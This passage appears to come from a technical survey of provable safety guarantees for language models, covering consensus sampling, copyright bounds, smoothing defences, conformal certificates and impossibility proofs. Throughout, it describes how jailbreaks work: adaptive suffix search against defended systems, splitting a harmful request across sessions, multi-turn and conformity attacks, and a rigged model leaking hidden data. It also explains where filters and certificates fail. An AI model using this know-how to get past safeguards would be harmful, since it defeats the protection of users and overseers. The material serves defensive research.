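In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used one image model as two safe sources and, as a third, a version of it rigged to hide a 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a rigged picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This agrees with the theory. The rigged source gives nearly every ordinary picture a probability of zero, so Z is about 1/2 and the expected abstention rates are 50% with one round and 6% with four. But the two safe sources overlapped completely because they were the same model, and separately trained models would not.

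### Whether enough models are safe on an attacker's prompt

The assumption that s of the models are safe has to hold for the prompt the attacker sends. If a jailbreak gives three models harm probabilities of 0.3 each, the bound for ten rounds is 3, which excludes nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in one model, than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them. The templates that Kapoor and colleagues tried also worked on several models. The worst template could differ from model to model, so this doesn't prove that one prompt jailbreaks all of them, but an attacker with copies of several models can search for such a prompt.

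Setting s to 1 gives the strongest protection, because the risk is then at most R times that of the safest model on that prompt. An attacker therefore has to break every model with the same prompt. But one rigged model can make the program abstain every time by giving all ordinary answers a probability of zero.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. If every round fails, the program goes back to the rejected answers, keeps those with the highest acceptance probabilities, and returns the one to which the models with the highest probabilities give the most weight in total. The risk bound becomes

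p(x) ≤ R · (average harm probability of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns a harmful answer. The paper treats the second term as negligible because Z is above zero. But with a Z of 10⁻⁹ and a hundred rounds, (1 − Z)^R is almost exactly 1, and the bound is no better than ρ.

For jailbreaks, the paper assumes that a majority of the models behave reasonably on any prompt. It also considers safe models turning unsafe until half the group is unsafe, but it supports that case only with experiments, without a theoretical guarantee. After someone judges an answer unsafe, a feedback step can remove a model from later, similar tasks. This may help against the next attempt, but it doesn't prevent the first harmful answer.

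The experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of real models. The paper reports how often the final response came from a safe model and how often the program abstained. It doesn't list how often the response came from an unsafe model, which is the remainder.

| Unsafe models | Consensus sampling: safe model | Consensus sampling: abstained | Consensus sampling: unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: unsafe model |
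|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper counts an abstention as a failure, and so concludes that the new method is about five times safer. If the concern is harmful output, an abstention is safe, and by that measure the new method did worse in all three settings. An unsafe model's answer isn't necessarily harmful, so these shares are only a rough guide to p(x).

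### Near access-freeness and token budgets

Copyright research also compares a model with a safer one. Under US law, someone who sues for copying must show that the new work is substantially similar to the original and that its maker had access to it. In 2023, Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak therefore proposed a condition called near access-freeness. It requires that, for every copyrighted work c, prompt x and answer y, the model's probability of answering x with y is at most 2^k times that of a reference model trained without c. The model's chance of copying c is then at most 2^k times the chance that the reference model produces something similar by accident.

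They also showed how to build such a model from any training method. The developer splits the data so that each work is in only one half, and trains one model on each half. The final model gives each answer a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. If the two distributions overlap by a quarter, rescaling multiplies the lower probabilities by four, so k is 2 for that prompt. The method resembles consensus sampling with s = 1, except that it rescales where consensus sampling abstains.

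*Anchored Decoding* imposes a limit of this kind token by token. It uses a "risky" model trained on all kinds of text and a small safe model trained only on openly licensed text. The user sets a total budget K for the answer. At each step, the program chooses the next-token distribution that is closest to the risky model's while keeping its divergence from the safe model's within the available budget. The result is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. Steps on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the program saves the rest for later steps. If the risky model assigns much higher probability than the safe model to words in the prompt, such as the opening of a famous novel, the program reduces the budget before the answer begins, because copying tends to start early.

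The limit on the probability of every text, described earlier, applies only to the worst-case version of the method. The main version limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio over the answers that the system gives. This average can stay within the limit even when the ratio for one answer is very large. With natural logarithms and a K of 20, the average limit alone would allow a text that the safe model writes with probability 10⁻³⁰ to appear almost 30% of the time. The worst-case version would limit the same text to e²⁰ · 10⁻³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²². According to the paper, the average is preferable because courts look at the overall similarity of two works, and the worst-case version is better for fluency but worse for factual accuracy.

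The main experiments used passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, 53% of the factual claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone and 44% for the best competing method. The system ran 1.1 times slower than the risky model.

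These tests used budgets of 0.1 to 20 per token for answers of up to 200 tokens, so even the smallest K was 20, which gives a B of about 500 million in the worst-case version. The method also doesn't cover copyrighted text that the user puts in the prompt, since the safe model would then be likely to repeat it. A developer who used a safe model to prevent harmful answers would have the same problem if an attacker pasted in a dangerous recipe and asked for a translation.

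### Verbatim copying within the rules

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness can hold while a model copies its training data word for word. The first proof builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke. Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas, so Cohen considers a user who knows only the ideas. A deliberately bad training method produces a model that stores every work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. For other prompts, the model behaves like an ordinary language model.

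In an example of the two-model construction, a children's book is in the first half of the data, and the user sends a description such as "advice in rhyme for proceeding in life". The first model returns the book with probability 1. The second was not trained on the book and behaves like an ordinary model, so it gives that exact text a tiny probability, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the book and zero for every other text. After rescaling, the book has a probability of 1.

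The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because it allows k to depend on the prompt. For this prompt, k is about 332 bits, and the theorem's limit on the probability of copying is 1. Consensus sampling with s = 1 would have abstained, since its probability of returning the book in each round was at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Cohen's second proof shows that a small, fixed k doesn't solve the problem either. For any k above zero, there is a model that satisfies the condition for every prompt, with pure coin flips as the reference, but lets a user reconstruct the entire training set. One such model answers the question "what is bit number i?" with a single bit. For k = 0.1, it may give the correct bit with probability 2^0.1 / 2, or 53.6%, instead of 50%. One answer reveals almost nothing, but a user can repeat each question with fresh randomness and take the majority answer. By the same inequality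 that showed how many fixed seeds a majority vote needs, about 7,200 repetitions per bit are enough to recover all of a million bits with 99% probability. This attack is slow, since it takes over seven billion queries to recover a text of about 125,000 characters. A larger k allows much faster extraction. At k = 10, each answer can reveal ten bits with certainty.

Cohen calls a training method tainted if some fixed user, who knows only the ideas of a work, can make the model copy from its training data with more than 99% probability, whatever the data are. The replacement definition, clean-room copyright protection, excludes such methods under mild assumptions. It covers a user's whole interaction with the model and the work the user finally produces. In an imaginary clean room, the user works with a model whose training data exclude a given work and everything derived from it. A user is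 β-blameless if, for every excluded work, the user's probability of producing something similar to it in the clean room is at most β. A training method meets the definition if every β-blameless user copies in the real world with probability at most κ.

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if each copyrighted work has left traces in at most one item of the training data. Differential privacy limits how much any single item can change the trained model, and the limit holds however many prompts the user then sends. Apart from a small failure term, κ is about e^ε · N · β, where ε measures the privacy loss and N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ for this case, which matches the formula only if the factor e^ε is left out. Cohen guesses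 that a careful user can reach a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so even the 10% guarantee is barely achievable.

The definition doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because it protects only people who try not to copy. Someone who sets out to extract a harmful answer is not blameless, so the definition doesn't limit what they can obtain.

### How ratio bounds multiply over several answers

Suppose an attacker exchanges n prompts and answers with a system whose answers each satisfy the ratio bound with factor B, and the system uses fresh randomness every time. The probability of a particular exchange is a product, with one factor for each prompt that the attacker chooses and one for each answer. If we replace the system with the reference, the attacker's factors stay the same, and each answer's factor shrinks by at most B. For any set W of exchanges, therefore,

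Pr[exchange with the system is in W] ≤ Bⁿ · Pr[exchange with the reference is in W].

The bounds add up when measured in bits, so a limit of 10 bits per answer becomes 100 bits for ten answers. Average limits such as the K in *Anchored Decoding* add up too.

The growth matters only for harm that depends on several answers together. If one answer is enough to cause harm, the bound for repeated queries applies with δ = B · S(H), where S(H) is the reference's largest harm probability on any prompt. With B = 1,000 and S(H) = 10⁻⁹, the probability that ten answers include a harmful one is at most 10⁻⁵. If the harm requires all ten answers, the factor is B¹⁰ = 10³⁰, so the bound is useful only if the same attacker's probability of success against the reference is well below 10⁻³⁰.

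Kalai and colleagues show that under consensus sampling, a malicious model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits in one answer, where R is the number of rounds and the 1 is added because abstaining also conveys information. With four rounds, the limit is about 2.3 bits. The card number in their image test took 67 bits, so the bound rules out leaking all of it in one image but not over 29 images. They state that their bounds apply to each prompt separately and don't cover harm from several interactions.

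### Harm in pieces

The factor Bⁿ limits the damage if the reference is safe against the whole sequence of requests, but often it won't be. Suppose an attacker splits the instructions for a poison into five questions about solubility, temperature, equipment, storage and dosage. A reference model that knows ordinary chemistry answers all five, and the attacker combines the answers. Each answer is outside the harmful set, so p(x) can be zero for all five prompts, and the bound is correct. But the reference's chance of producing the harmful combination may be close to 1, and then a comparison with it doesn't rule anything out, however small B is.

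A judge who sees the whole conversation can catch this, so an attacker may use a new session, a different account or another company's model for each question. The fifth prompt then contains nothing about the other four. Work in 2026 on composition addresses, in general terms, what remains of a guarantee when several certified answers or components feed into one result. Work on cross-session requests aims to recognise related requests that arrive separately.

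An operator can define harm over everything one person has asked, but this requires linking that person's sessions and storing more of what users say. Alternatively, the operator can add the individual pieces of a harmful answer to the harmful set. This restores a per-answer bound, but it also means refusing students and chemists who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons. Neither option covers a piece that the attacker gets from another operator's model or from a textbook.

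## Certificates for limited changes to a prompt and for randomly drawn prompts

Bounds that hold for every prompt make a model refuse more often, and they need a reference model that stays safe under attack. A developer can get more useful bounds by proving a weaker guarantee, which might cover only limited changes to a given prompt, or bound the average harm over prompts drawn from a stated distribution instead of the harm from the worst prompt.

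### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, a method from research on image classifiers, runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and averages the results. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of the altered copies, so it can't change the average much, however erratic the classifier is.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply this to a detector that reads a prompt and decides whether it is harmful. One of their noise types masks each token independently with probability β. Let g(x) be the share of noisy copies of prompt x that the detector flags, averaged over all possible copies. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt x and gets x′. With probability β^d the noise masks all d replaced positions, and x could then have produced the same noisy copy just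 as easily. Even if the detector misses every other copy of x′,

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, β^d is 0.01. If the detector flags 99.9% of the noisy copies of the original, it flags at least 0.9% of the noisy copies of every version with two replaced tokens, including versions an attacker optimised with full access to the detector. The program therefore has to treat a prompt as harmful even when the detector flags fewer than 1% of its noisy copies. The argument compares the two prompts position by position, so it doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens.

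### SmoothLLM's vote

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, adds the noise to the prompt that a chatbot answers. It targets attacks that append a string of odd characters to a harmful request. An automated search such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) finds these strings. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, changes a random share q of the characters in each copy, and gets an answer to each. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

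Let a be the probability that a single noisy copy gets a harmless answer. The copies are independent, so the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, where t runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

To put a number on a, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on attacks against two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but didn't reach zero. For Llama 2 under GCG attacks and random character swaps, their fitted curve is

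success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which never drops below 1.3%. They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε when at least k of its characters have changed.

If the whole prompt has m characters, the suffix has s of them, and the program changes M characters in total, then

a ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), where i runs from k to the smaller of M and s.

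The sum is the probability that at least k of the M random changes land in the suffix. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program changes 24 characters (10%). On average ten changes land in the suffix, and at least six do so with probability 97.8%. The fitted curve gives 4.4% at k = 6, so they set ε to 0.05, and a is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With ten copies, the vote then fails with probability at most about 2 in 100,000. If the suffix were strictly 6-unstable (ε = 0), the bound would be about 2 in 100 million.

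Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies to reach a 95% success rate, but by their formula three copies already give 98.6%. If the judge could reliably recognise harmful answers, returning any harmless answer among the ten would work better than a vote, because an attack would then succeed only if all ten copies gave harmful answers. A vote makes more sense with a crude judge, such as one that looks for refusal phrases and counts every ordinary answer as a jailbreak.

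The weakness of SmoothLLM's certificate is how ε is estimated. The definition requires a bound for the suffix that the attacker uses, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. An average success rate of 4.4% after six changes can include a few suffixes that survive every time. Against a suffix that survives the changes half the time, the same ten-copy vote could fail about 40% of the time. With ε estimated from averages, the certificate is therefore an average guarantee over the kind of suffix tested.

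### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check uses no random noise. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), it deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to the last d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore detects the attack at least as often as the filter detects the original request alone, whatever the suffix contains.

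If a deterministic filter catches a particular request, the method is certain to detect that request with any suffix of up to d tokens. The method's published accuracies, 92% and 99% for two filters, are averages over harmful requests, so an attacker can still look for a request that the filter misses even without a suffix.

Erase-and-check also gives the filter many chances to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and d is 20, the program checks 21 texts per prompt and rejects between 1% and 21% of harmless prompts, depending on how often the errors coincide.

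### The ideal average and the running system

The smoothing bound applies to g(x), an average over all possible noisy copies. A running system draws a limited number of new copies for each query and can use only their results.

With an unlimited number of copies, SmoothLLM's vote would succeed whenever a is above 1/2. With ten copies, the vote in the example has a failure probability of 2 in 100,000 for every query, so an attacker who sends 10,000 queries could succeed at least once with a probability of up to 19%.

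The difference is larger for detectors. Chen and colleagues computed their certificates for a detector that treats a prompt as harmful if g(x) is at least 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. A system that checks ten copies would detect a prompt at that threshold only once in about 2,200 queries. For a 95% chance of at least one flagged copy, it would need about 65,000 copies per query. With that many, a harmless prompt would also trigger an alarm almost half the time if the detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of its noisy copies.

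The result is a prompt-by-prompt guarantee for the permitted alterations of one request. For each altered version, the chance of a miss is at most δ, provided the attacker doesn't know the noise. For example, if g(x′) is at least 1% for every version with two replaced tokens, then for any particular version, the chance that the detector flags none of about 460 fresh copies is at most 1%.

The developer can also get a guarantee that holds for all permitted prompts at once by fixing the noise in advance, as with the fixed seeds for majority votes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to replace two tokens in a 20-token prompt. By the union bound, about 3,100 randomly chosen mask patterns are enough to catch all of these versions with 99% probability, even if the attacker then reads the list of patterns. This works because the number of permitted changes is small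 enough for the union bound to be useful.

### Attacks from above, knapsacks from below

A successful attack gives an upper bound on a defence's robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Chen and colleagues measured both.

Their attack, I²-GCG, searches for a 20-token suffix by trying replacements and running the complete defended system on each candidate. Earlier tests often optimised the suffix against the bare model and then tried it on the defended one. Llama-3-8B behind a filter that blocks improbable text refused all 50 harmful requests when the suffixes were optimised against the bare model, but none when they were optimised against the whole system. Chen and colleagues used I²-GCG against four deterministic defences on three models. The refusal rate fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and to 2% in the other.

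Three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, still refused between 62% and 88% of the requests under the same attack. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of real robustness. Noise makes it hard to measure whether a replacement helped, so the search may miss suffixes that work. Twenty tokens are also enough to change what a request means. For example, a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger makes the request harmless, and a good detector should then classify it as harmless.

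To find a lower bound on g(x′), they assume that only g(x) is known about the detector and look for the detector with that value that would do worst on x′. This is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity, here with the items that have the lowest total value. Each possible noisy text z is an item. Its weight is the probability that x produces z, and its value is the probability that x′ does. The program sorts the texts by the ratio of value to weight and adds them, starting with the lowest ratio, until their total weight reaches g(x). The worst detector flags these texts, which are likely for x and unlikely for x′, and their total value is the lower bound.

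With masking noise, texts that show at least one replaced position have a total weight of 1 − β^d and zero value, while texts with every replaced position masked have value equal to their weight. Filling the bag gives the same lower bound as before, g(x) − (1 − β^d). No method can prove a larger lower bound from g(x) alone, because a detector that attains this one would be consistent with everything the certifier knows.

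Chen and colleagues estimated g(x) from a million noisy copies with 99% confidence, so even if the detector flags every copy, they can only conclude that g(x) is at least 0.9999954. The table gives the lower bound on g(x′) that the formula yields in this best case.

| Replaced tokens | 10% masking | 25% masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.000095 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
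| 7 | 0 | 0.000056 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.000011 |

With the threshold of 0.000046, no certificate of this type can cover more than four replaced tokens at 10% masking or seven at 25%. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times to make the prompts longer, the average certificate for Llama-3-8B came close to these limits, covering 3.88 tokens at 10% and 6.84 at 25%.

On the original requests, which are short, the average was about two tokens for a GPT-4o detector and 1.82 for Llama-3-8B with 10% masking. These averages are close to the largest useful value. Chen and colleagues counted by hand the tokens that carry each request's harmful meaning and found that an attacker can replace only 2.12 tokens on average before the request may stop being harmful.

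The results depend heavily on the low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1, the average fell to zero. At 10% masking, replacing a single token lowers the bound by 0.9, so even a detector that flagged every copy would narrowly miss the new threshold. They chose the original threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they warn that those tests don't independently estimate its false-alarm rate.

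A separate setting for suffixes left the first ten tokens untouched, added padding at the end, and applied noise to everything after the first ten. With 25% noise, the Llama-3-8B detector's certificates covered about six and a half replaced tokens on average. When the noise replaced everything after the first ten tokens, the certified number became infinite, because nothing the attacker wrote there could then affect the detector's output. An infinite certificate therefore doesn't show that the detector works well.

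For Llama-3-8B, the certificates cover six or seven replaced tokens, while the attack added 20 tokens and still failed on 64% to 82% of the requests, depending on the type of noise. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since one counts a detector's verdicts and the other counts refusals by the whole system. For changes between these sizes, nobody has shown whether a successful attack exists.

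### Attacks that reword the request

Many jailbreaks put the request into a story, give the model a role to play, or spread the question over several turns, with no suffix to erase or disturb. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested six defences against 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For each defence, they stated its assumption about attacks and predicted what would happen if the assumption were false. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded across the six models. Without a defence, it was 13.3% for single-message attacks.

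| Defence | Assumption about the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A suffix that fails when characters change | 15.2% succeeded |
| Erase-and-check | A suffix of limited length | 13.2% succeeded, however much the program erased |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording the prompt breaks the attack | 16.0% succeeded |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking and rewriting parts of the prompt removes the attack | 10.7% succeeded |
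| Perplexity filter | The attack is improbable text | No alarm in 3,000 records |
| Sequential monitor | Suspicion grows from turn to turn | Alarm in 12.1% of successful attacks over several turns and 15.1% of other conversations |

The theorems for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check don't apply to a story about a chemist, because it has no fragile suffix, so the audit doesn't refute them. Published work leaves open how the monitor should combine evidence from successive turns. Pratap and colleagues used a standard statistical rule that detects a change as fast as possible, provided that the scores rise once an attack begins. Here the scores didn't rise, because each question looked innocent.

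Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks without any defence, so a defence could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse. Of the other two, Phi-4 complied with 24 attacks and Granite 4.1 with 56. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's figure to 38. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the random characters disturb the model's refusals more than they disturb the attack. That is plausible, but the increase is only weak evidence for it, because the p-value is about 0.03 and chance alone would produce one or two such results among 30 combinations of model and defence.

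Attacks over several turns succeeded much more often. They worked 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack, and 5% of the time against OLMo 3.1. The audit used ready-made prompts that weren't adapted to the defence, so a determined attacker could do better.

### Certified risk for random conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify the probability that a randomly drawn conversation leads to a catastrophic answer. They argue that asking whether any such conversation exists doesn't separate good models from bad ones, because one can be found for any model if there are enough possible conversations.

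They took 68 harmful goals from a standard test set, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write 100 related but milder questions, and they linked questions with similar meanings. They defined several ways of drawing a conversation. One picks questions at random and sometimes puts a known jailbreak text in front. Another moves from question to question along the links. An adaptive version tends to move towards the harmful goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal.

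For each goal and each way of drawing, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds of these intervals over the 40 cybercrime goals for models current in 2025.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
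| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

This guarantee is an average over a specific distribution of conversations. The two intervals for gpt-oss-120b don't overlap, although the model and the goals are the same. The bound also isn't guaranteed to hold against adaptive attackers in general, because the adaptive questions follow one fixed rule for reacting to answers, and an attacker with a better rule draws from a different distribution.

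The intervals are wide because the sample is only 50 conversations. Even if none of them leads to harm, the upper end is 7.1%, so this design can't certify a lower rate of harm for any model. It can give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, as with DeepSeek-R1, than that a model is safe.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal methods use a calibration sample to set a threshold or bound that holds at a chosen rate for new cases. They assume the new cases come from the same source as the sample, or more exactly, that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change their joint distribution.

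Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use this to bound the risk of a filtered language model. While the model writes, a guard model scores each completed claim, and if the score is too risky the program discards the claim and samples another. To certify the system, they run it on N calibration prompts and take the average risk R that the guard assigns to the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With confidence 1 − δ, the average risk for new prompts is at most the number r above R that solves

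N · h(R, r) = ln(1/δ), with h(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A second formula, based on the binomial distribution, sometimes gives a tighter bound, and the method uses the smaller result. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 7.5%.

As printed, the theorem bounds the risk of a single prompt, but its proof uses the average risk, and only a bound on the average can hold in general. In the row system, where one prompt in a hundred always gets a harmful answer, the average risk is 1%, but a random prompt has a 1% chance of carrying a 100% risk, even if the developer chose a confidence of 99.9%.

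Kang and colleagues tested the method on two standard sets of harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached, and the measured risk stayed below the certified 10% in every setting they tried. They acknowledge that new attack strategies developed after release may invalidate the bound. The risk is also the guard's own score, so when the same guard filters the answers, a harmful answer that it misclassifies as harmless passes the filter and counts as safe in the certificate.

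### From the average to each prompt

Conformal prediction, the best-known method of this family, returns a set of answers that contains a correct one at a promised rate, such as 90%. That rate, called the coverage, is an average over prompts. If 90% of the prompts are easy and have 99% coverage, the hard 10% can have only 9% coverage and the average is still 90%.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, note that exact coverage for each prompt is impossible without further assumptions. An example with harm instead of coverage shows why. Suppose one system never does harm, and another is identical except that it always does harm on one prompt x. If x makes up a share D(x) of all prompts, a test on n random prompts includes x with probability at most n · D(x). If the test misses x, its results are the same for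 both systems, and so is any certificate based on them. With a million test prompts and a D(x) of one in a billion, the test misses x at least 99.9% of the time. A method that almost never certifies the harmful system as safe on x can therefore almost never certify the harmless one either.

Paraphrases raised Phi-4's estimated harm probability from about one in a million to 19%. This is evidence against assuming that similar prompts have similar harm probabilities, an assumption that would let tests on other prompts provide evidence about x.

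Ye and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee that is achievable. Their threshold depends on chosen features of the prompt, such as its difficulty, and coverage holds on average for groups of prompts that those features describe. An attacker can still choose the worst prompt within a group. In a simulation with a target error rate of 10%, a single threshold failed too often on hard prompts, while theirs kept the error rate close to the target at all ten difficulty levels.

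### Questions that react to the system

The assumption about where new cases come from fails when an attacker can respond to the certified system. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated small open models to 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions. Coverage fell to 74% when they added to the same questions an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

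Attackers can do more damage by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su combined four models into one system and let an attacker first ask it the questions without any pressure. The attacker, who did not know the right answers, then targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a developer monitoring the overall figure would barely notice.

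Coverage matters in practice if the system acts on its own when only one answer remains in the set and otherwise asks a person. When the pressure changed the combined system's answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the attacker's answer in 12% of cases. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested.

A common fix for conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. It has no effect here, because the questions are the same in calibration and in use. If the invented conversation counts as part of the prompt, the distribution of prompts changes. But the attacker chooses the new distribution and can change it again, so the developer doesn't know which weights to use.

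Calibrating on questions with the same kind of pressure restores 90% coverage by making the sets of answers larger. The system then acts on its own for 3.6% of the questions, down from 44.6%. The effect of pressure also varies by model. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Even if the prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, there are far more of them, and the worst of a billion prompts is likely to be worse than the worst of a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the small sample to the large one.

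The method measures the harm probability p of each test prompt and converts it to a score s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If s(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) ≈ c − b · s(n),

with constants c and b that the method fits to the ten highest scores in the test. In terms of p, this means that the logarithm of the harm probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor for every tenfold increase in n. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

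The main test covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four models, two versions each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the largest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the largest value among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

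The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4. In most of the tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because that is quick to compute exactly. It is therefore only a stand-in for the chance of a useful harmful answer.

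A developer who expects 100,000 prompts of a known kind can use such a forecast to decide whether to fix a problem before release. The forecast gives no guarantee against an attacker, who needn't draw prompts from the test distribution. Even for prompts from that distribution, the fitted curve rises towards 100% as the number of prompts grows. In the example, it gives 32% for the worst of a million prompts and 75% for the worst of 100 million. An attacker who searches doesn't have to send that many. Against Llama-3-8B with the filter for improbable text, I²-GCG found a working suffix for 99.3% of the requests in at most 500 steps each.

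## Proofs that some guarantees cannot be given

The certificates described so far either cover only some prompts or make the system refuse more often. Four papers offer proofs that better engineering can't remove limits like these. A useful test case for these proofs is a program that refuses every request. Its harm probability is zero for every prompt, so it meets even the certain guarantee. A sound proof that safety is impossible must therefore include a premise that is false for this program.

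### A small harmful component and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators. P₋ behaves badly and has a small weight α, while P₊ behaves well and has the remaining weight. Before any prompt arrives, the model writes a text s with probability

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s).

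After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues like P₋ are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore raises the weight of P₋. Suppose α is one in a million and each token of the attacker's prompt is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After ten tokens, P₋ has a weight of about 0.1%. After 20 tokens, its odds have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and its weight is just over 50%. After 30 tokens, its weight is 99.9%. If the developer makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more tokens to reach the same weight.

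The theorem has three premises. The weight α is above zero. P₋ stays harmful after every prompt, which Wolf and colleagues express by scoring sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and requiring that the average score of its next sentence never exceed some negative number γ. Finally, P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊, which means that in a text written by P₋, each new sentence adds more than β to the logarithm of the odds on average, however long the text already is. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

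(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. If γ is −1, so that P₋ does nothing but harm, some prompt brings the model's harm probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes. This rules out a prompt-by-prompt guarantee with any δ below 1, and therefore the two stronger guarantees as well. An average guarantee can survive, because ordinary users may almost never send such a prompt. The program that refuses everything escapes because it has no harmful component.

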